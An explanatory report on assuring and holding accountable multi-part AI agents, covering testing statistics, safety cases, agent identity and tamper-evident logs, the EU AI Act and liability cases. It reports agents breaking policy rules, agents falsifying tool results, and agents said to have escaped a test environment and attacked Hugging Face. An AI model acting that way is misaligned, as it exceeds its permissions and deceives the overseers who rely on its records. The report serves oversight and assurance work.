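A hundred clean runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To support its claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 complaints lead to an overpayment, the shop would need about 30,000 clean runs, or three months of complaints at 10,000 a month. If one run failed, the shop would need about 47,000 runs in total with no second failure.

For the most dangerous systems, it is impractical to show safety by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of aircraft, where the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure is about one in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Engineers instead study the design until they have good reason to think it has few or no faults, and then use testing to support that judgement. If they are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours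 without failure can justify expecting about 10n more. The shop could become that confident in its guard by reading the code. Bloomfield and Rushby think this isn't feasible for AI models, because people don't understand well enough how they work.

The 3/n rule also assumes that each run is a separate, representative test. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* examines 456 recorded runs of a telecom agent, four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The agent never broke a rule against making more than one tool call in a message. Treating all 456 runs as independent gives an upper limit of 0.66% on the violation rate, but counting only the 114 tasks gives 2.6%. Likewise, 30,000 runs based on 300 complaints might show only that the failure rate is below 1%. Steps within one run are even less independent, since each depends on what came before.

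The test runs must also resemble actual use. A test from a quiet month may be a poor guide to December, when couriers are late and several agents may work on one order. Use may also change as customers learn which complaints get paid.

Passing a test is evidence only about what the test measures. The telecom agent followed the rule to check a customer's data usage before selling more data in all 181 runs where the rule applied. In one of those runs, it checked twice, saw that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, and sold a top-up anyway. In 30 runs, the agent broke policy by restoring a phone line after reading that its contract had ended, and the benchmark scored 22 of those runs as successes. A low benchmark failure rate therefore puts no upper bound on policy violations unless someone also measures how many violations the benchmark misses.

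### After a model, rule or safeguard changes

If the shop replaces the executor's model, the 30,000 clean runs are evidence only about the old system. According to Bensalem and colleagues, the contracts can stay the same, but developers must estimate the probabilities again from new runs. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, a shop that relied on live complaints would have to start collecting runs again just as it finished.

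A good assurance case limits what has to be repeated.

| Evidence | After a new executor model |
|---|---|
| Review and tests of the guard | Still valid, because the guard uses no model |
| Inspection of access rights | Still valid if the new model gets the same rights |
| Tests of the executor | The shop must repeat them |
| Share of the executor's errors that the critic catches | The shop must measure it again, because the new model may make different mistakes |
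| Success rate of complete runs | The shop must measure it again |

The shop could run stored complaints through the new system with payments switched off, which is quicker than waiting for new ones. However, old complaints don't cover new products or policies, and the system's answers must be checked against what the current policy requires.

Adding a safeguard also changes the system. The telecom study tested a gate that would have refused all 30 forbidden line restorations. This supports an exact guarantee that a system with the gate will follow that rule, provided that every relevant call passes through the gate. But the researcher didn't continue the runs after the refusals, so we don't know what the agent would have done next. It might have explained the problem to the customer or tried something worse. The study's results for the other 19 rules therefore can't be assumed to hold for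 the system with the gate.

Mirto and colleagues surveyed 262 papers and found only 14 that were mainly about how long evidence stays valid. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance for medical devices that use AI on change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out planned changes and how it will check them.

### Architecture, guards or probabilities

Nowaczyk argues that reliability depends chiefly on the architecture, meaning how designers divide a system, restrict the messages between its parts and supervise it. Results from the sepsis task support this, because the safety lead and document helped teams even though the model stayed the same. But the choice of model also matters, and a company can't work out how often the whole system will fail from a list of good components.

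Bloomfield and Rushby are more sceptical of AI components, and want the safety argument to depend on them as little as possible and rest on simpler guards that engineers can verify. A critic model would be a welcome addition to Nowaczyk's architecture, but Bloomfield and Rushby would give it little weight as evidence. Their approach gives the strongest argument for overpayments at the shop, because a conventional program can read everything it needs from a database.

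This approach is harder to apply when the guard has to interpret its surroundings. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area, but a care robot needs AI to recognise a resident. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so it never predicted her path. A guard that relied on that information would have failed too. A second, differently built detector would probably help, but they see no feasible way to show that the two fail independently.

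Probabilistic contracts are meant for such cases, where no absolute guarantee is available. They make clear what a developer has to measure, but the care robot's numbers are only illustrations, and no established method can yet reliably estimate such probabilities for a real agent, whose steps depend on one another. For now, it seems best to use a simple guard wherever one can prevent an irreversible mistake, and measured probabilities for the remaining risks. If those risks include serious injury and the measurements are weak, the robot should need a person's approval for more of its actions.

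### Published cases

Nobody seems to have published a complete assurance case for a working agent with a planner, executor and critic, though companies may have written some and kept them private. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists published cases for AI, including one for a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. The case study in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which covers deceptive models and dangerous weapons knowledge, builds on theoretical sketches.

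*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) is closer, because it concerns a system that acts. It presents a partial safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that takes camera images and natural-language instructions. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and a hazard analysis breaks this into subgoals such as rejecting dangerous instructions. The case doesn't cover handoffs between a planner, an executor and a critic.

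The telecom study gives the most detailed accounting for an agent with tools, although it doesn't argue that the agent is safe enough. The agent followed seven of the 20 policy rules in every test run where they applied and broke the other 13 at least once. Four kinds of check together flagged 407 of the 456 runs, but the study does not count the remaining 49 as safe, because the checks could have missed something. It records the overall risk of breaking the policy as unaddressed.

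*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for graded certification like that in aviation and the car industry, where more dangerous functions need stronger evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough scale, with weak assurance for failure rates around 1 in 1,000, modest for 1 in a million and strong for 1 in a billion. The shop's target of 1 in 10,000 falls between weak and modest.

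## Records, identities and legal responsibility

No matter how good its safeguards are, the shop will sometimes pay the wrong amount, and an auditor, an insurer or a court may then ask who authorised the payment. A trace kept for debugging can show which component proposed 45 euros, but may not show whose authority that component used or whether someone edited the trace afterwards.

### An identity for each component

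A quick way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to let it log in as an employee. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, warned the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the logs then don't show whether the agent or the employee took an action. An investigator therefore can't tell which of them was responsible for an unauthorised action. Members of the foundation reported seeing this at private equity firms.

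NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. In a composed agent, this would mean separate identities for the planner, executor and critic, even if all three run on the same model. A fixed access key doesn't prove identity, because anyone with a copy can use it.

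A name such as "executor" may also be too vague. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) distinguishes a program from a particular running copy of it. If the shop runs 50 copies of its executor, it needs to know which one handled the order. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes a short-lived identity for each agent, tied to a digital signature of its current code and model. Other software would check that identity whenever the agent performed a critical operation.

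The shop should also record the version of each component's instructions, since new instructions can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the shop has to trust the version number the developer reports.

Flanagan points out that knowing which software made a request reveals little about whether it should have permission. The record therefore also needs a chain of delegation, which links each action to the person or rule that allowed it.

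### Following the 45 euros

Suppose the shop's refunds manager has authorised the agent to settle late-delivery complaints with payments of up to 50 euros. A good record of the failed refund might then look like this.

| Entry | Who acted | Authority | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refunds manager | Her job at the shop | Her approval of the agent and the 50-euro limit |
| 2 | Orchestrator | The manager's approval | A permission for one refund on this order, which expires after an hour |
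| 3 | Planner | Right to read the order | Model and prompt versions, the order record with the 12-euro refund, and the instructions it wrote |
| 4 | Executor | The permission in entry 2 | Model and prompt versions, a dated copy of the policy page with the 15% rate, and the proposed 45 euros |
| 5 | Critic | Right to approve this payment | Model version, a prompt that asks only for a check of the arithmetic, and the approval |
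| 6 | Payment tool | The permission and the critic's approval | The idempotency key, the amount and the bank's reference |

The payment was wrong, but it was within the limit, concerned the right order and used a valid permission, so the shop could not easily tell its bank that the agent had acted without authority. With this record, the shop can also look for the people who left the old policy page online and who limited the critic to checking arithmetic, provided that it keeps a history of who changed and approved each page and prompt. If the agent had used the manager's login, the bank's records would show only that she had paid 45 euros.

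Longer chains need more care, because a component might pass on more authority than it received. NIST mentions an emerging standard, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry authorisation through a chain of people and agents and narrow that authorisation at each handoff. Many companies could start with something simpler, because the customer-service systems that Reid and colleagues examined usually had only one handoff.

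A person's approval may also be weak evidence. NIST warns that reflexive approvals undermine accountability, so the record should include what the approver saw. Approval of a screen that showed only "refund, 45 euros" is weaker evidence than approval of one that also showed the earlier refund and the current policy.

### Records that resist alteration

A common way to reveal changes to a log is to link its entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Let eₜ be entry t, and let H be a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Each entry's hash also depends on the previous one:

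hₜ = H(eₜ, hₜ₋₁)

If an employee later changes the rate in entry 4 from 15% to 10%, h₄, h₅ and h₆ no longer match. An employee who controls the whole log could recalculate all three, so the shop must regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor.

A hash chain can show that someone changed an entry, but not whether the entry was true when it was written. Some agents in the attack on Hugging Face falsified tool results, and a hash chain would have preserved the false versions. It also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. The payment tool and the bank should therefore write their own entries instead of relying on the executor's account.

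NIST has not settled on a method for agents to log their actions in a tamper-proof way, or for companies to tie those actions to a person's authorisation. It requested comment on both problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

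### The cost of keeping everything

Storage costs the shop little. If a complete record takes 1 megabyte, the records for 10,000 refunds a month take up 10 gigabytes. A company with 1,000 runs a day, each producing 20 megabytes of text, would accumulate only 3.6 terabytes in 180 days.

Privacy is a greater concern. Flanagan compares a log of visits to airline websites with an instruction to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and lets the traveller attend a job interview without their employer finding out. The instruction reveals the person's purpose and constraints as well as what they did. If several services use the same identifier for that person's agents, they could combine their records into a detailed profile.

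The shop could reduce this risk by keeping two records. A short one would contain identities, permissions, versions and hashes, and the shop might keep it for years. The second would contain the complaints and model outputs, with restricted access and an earlier deletion date. After deletion, the hashes could still confirm that the customer's copy was genuine, but the shop could no longer replay the run or find out why the planner omitted the subtraction.

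Each service also needs only part of the record. The bank must know that the payment has valid authorisation, but it doesn't need to see the customer's complaint. Flanagan notes that an agent can often prove it has authority without identifying the person who gave it.

### Four firms and the EU AI Act

Suppose a software company built the refund agent from another firm's model and a third firm's payment tool, then sold it to the shop. The customer would normally complain to the shop, which owes the refund. Whether the shop could recover its losses from the other companies would depend largely on its contracts and on who made which mistake.

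The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, imposes duties on top of these private arrangements. Under the Act, a provider is a firm that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer is a firm that uses the system professionally. Most of the duties below apply only to high-risk systems. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness generally is.

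| Firm | What it might answer for in the refund | Main duties if the system were high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A model that lacks a promised feature | Give firms that build on the model the information they need |
| Assembler | A critic without access to the order record | As provider, manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, and assess the system before sale |
| Shop | An outdated policy page | As deployer, follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers and monitor the system |
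| Tool supplier | A tool that pays twice for one idempotency key | Agree in writing to give the provider the necessary information and technical access |

The model developer's duty applies to general-purpose models however they are eventually used, with exceptions for some open-source models. The tool supplier's duty has an exception for free and open-source tools.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A bank that turned a general office agent into a credit assessor would therefore take on the provider's duties. Replacing the executor's model might count as a substantial modification if the change was not planned for in the original assessment.

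Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These rules apply to the system as a whole and do not expressly require each component to have its own identity or the logs to record the chain of delegation. A compliant log could therefore still leave it hard to reconstruct how one component handed a task to another.

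Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also design the system so that overseers remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. An approval step would do little to meet that requirement if tired reviewers approved everything. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

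These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Contract, data protection and sector rules still apply.

### Guidance for agents

Most guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices, including retaining evidence and notifying affected parties and the government. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that use them.

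The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unauthorised financial transactions can qualify. The 45-euro refund probably would not qualify, because the agent was trying to do its assigned job and stayed within its permission. A payment caused mainly by an instruction planted by an outsider would not qualify either, because the agencies count this as an instructed action. A shop that kept evidence only for control incidents would therefore lose the records of many harmful failures.

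Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy beforehand, allocate responsibility among staff and outside suppliers, and decide where a person must approve an action. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, warns in its 2026 oversight report that agents may exceed their intended authority and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions, and its existing supervision rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

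Australia is considering firmer requirements after an OpenAI agent breached a system at Services Australia, the government's benefits agency. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), examined reporting duties, criminal law and the government's response. The government accepted all 18 recommendations (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Under them, officials are to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour, but the recommendations do not create a new duty.

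### California's case against OpenAI

A pending case may help show how far a company is legally responsible for agents that act against its instructions. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It makes its allegations on "information and belief", and no court has yet ruled on them.

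| Subject | What OpenAI or METR has reported | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers | The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment |
| Earlier warnings | METR found that OpenAI paused some tests after an outage on 4 July and let them restart on 7 July | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped |
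| Other incidents | OpenAI says every major AI lab has identified the same challenge | OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| Openness | OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports and notified affected organisations | OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation |

METR's account of the outage gives some support to the claim that OpenAI had a warning, but it does not establish that the attack was legally foreseeable.

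Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants the court to stop the alleged practices, restore money people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each responsible defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). They could be far higher if it counted a violation for every user OpenAI had misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either sum.

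The state's argument is about the company's decisions, so the state may not need to establish which of the roughly 700 agents carried out each part of the attack. The case will probably be less useful for working out how to divide responsibility between separate firms, because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the tests.

### When nobody can identify the faulty component

Courts can hold a company responsible for its AI system's mistake without knowing what caused it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, without needing to find out why the chatbot had made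 the mistake. The decision does not bind other courts, but a shop whose agent promised a customer the wrong refund could face a similar claim.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, also bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or that the harm was foreseeable.

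The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers injuries, damage to property and loss of personal data. It applies to products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must normally prove a defect and a causal link to the harm, but not negligence. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows they are likely. It can also presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.

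Suppose a care robot injures a resident, and nobody can tell whether its planner or its collision check failed. The resident could still win a claim against the robot's manufacturer, and against the supplier of a component if the court found it defective. When several firms are liable, the resident can recover the full amount from any one of them, and that firm may then seek a share from the others. Records of identities, versions and handoffs could affect how the firms divide the cost. Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, so a firm that deletes its logs after six months may have no evidence left for its defence.

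The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the shop's 27-euro overpayment. To recover that money from the assembler, the shop would probably have to rely on its contract and show which mistakes were the assembler's.
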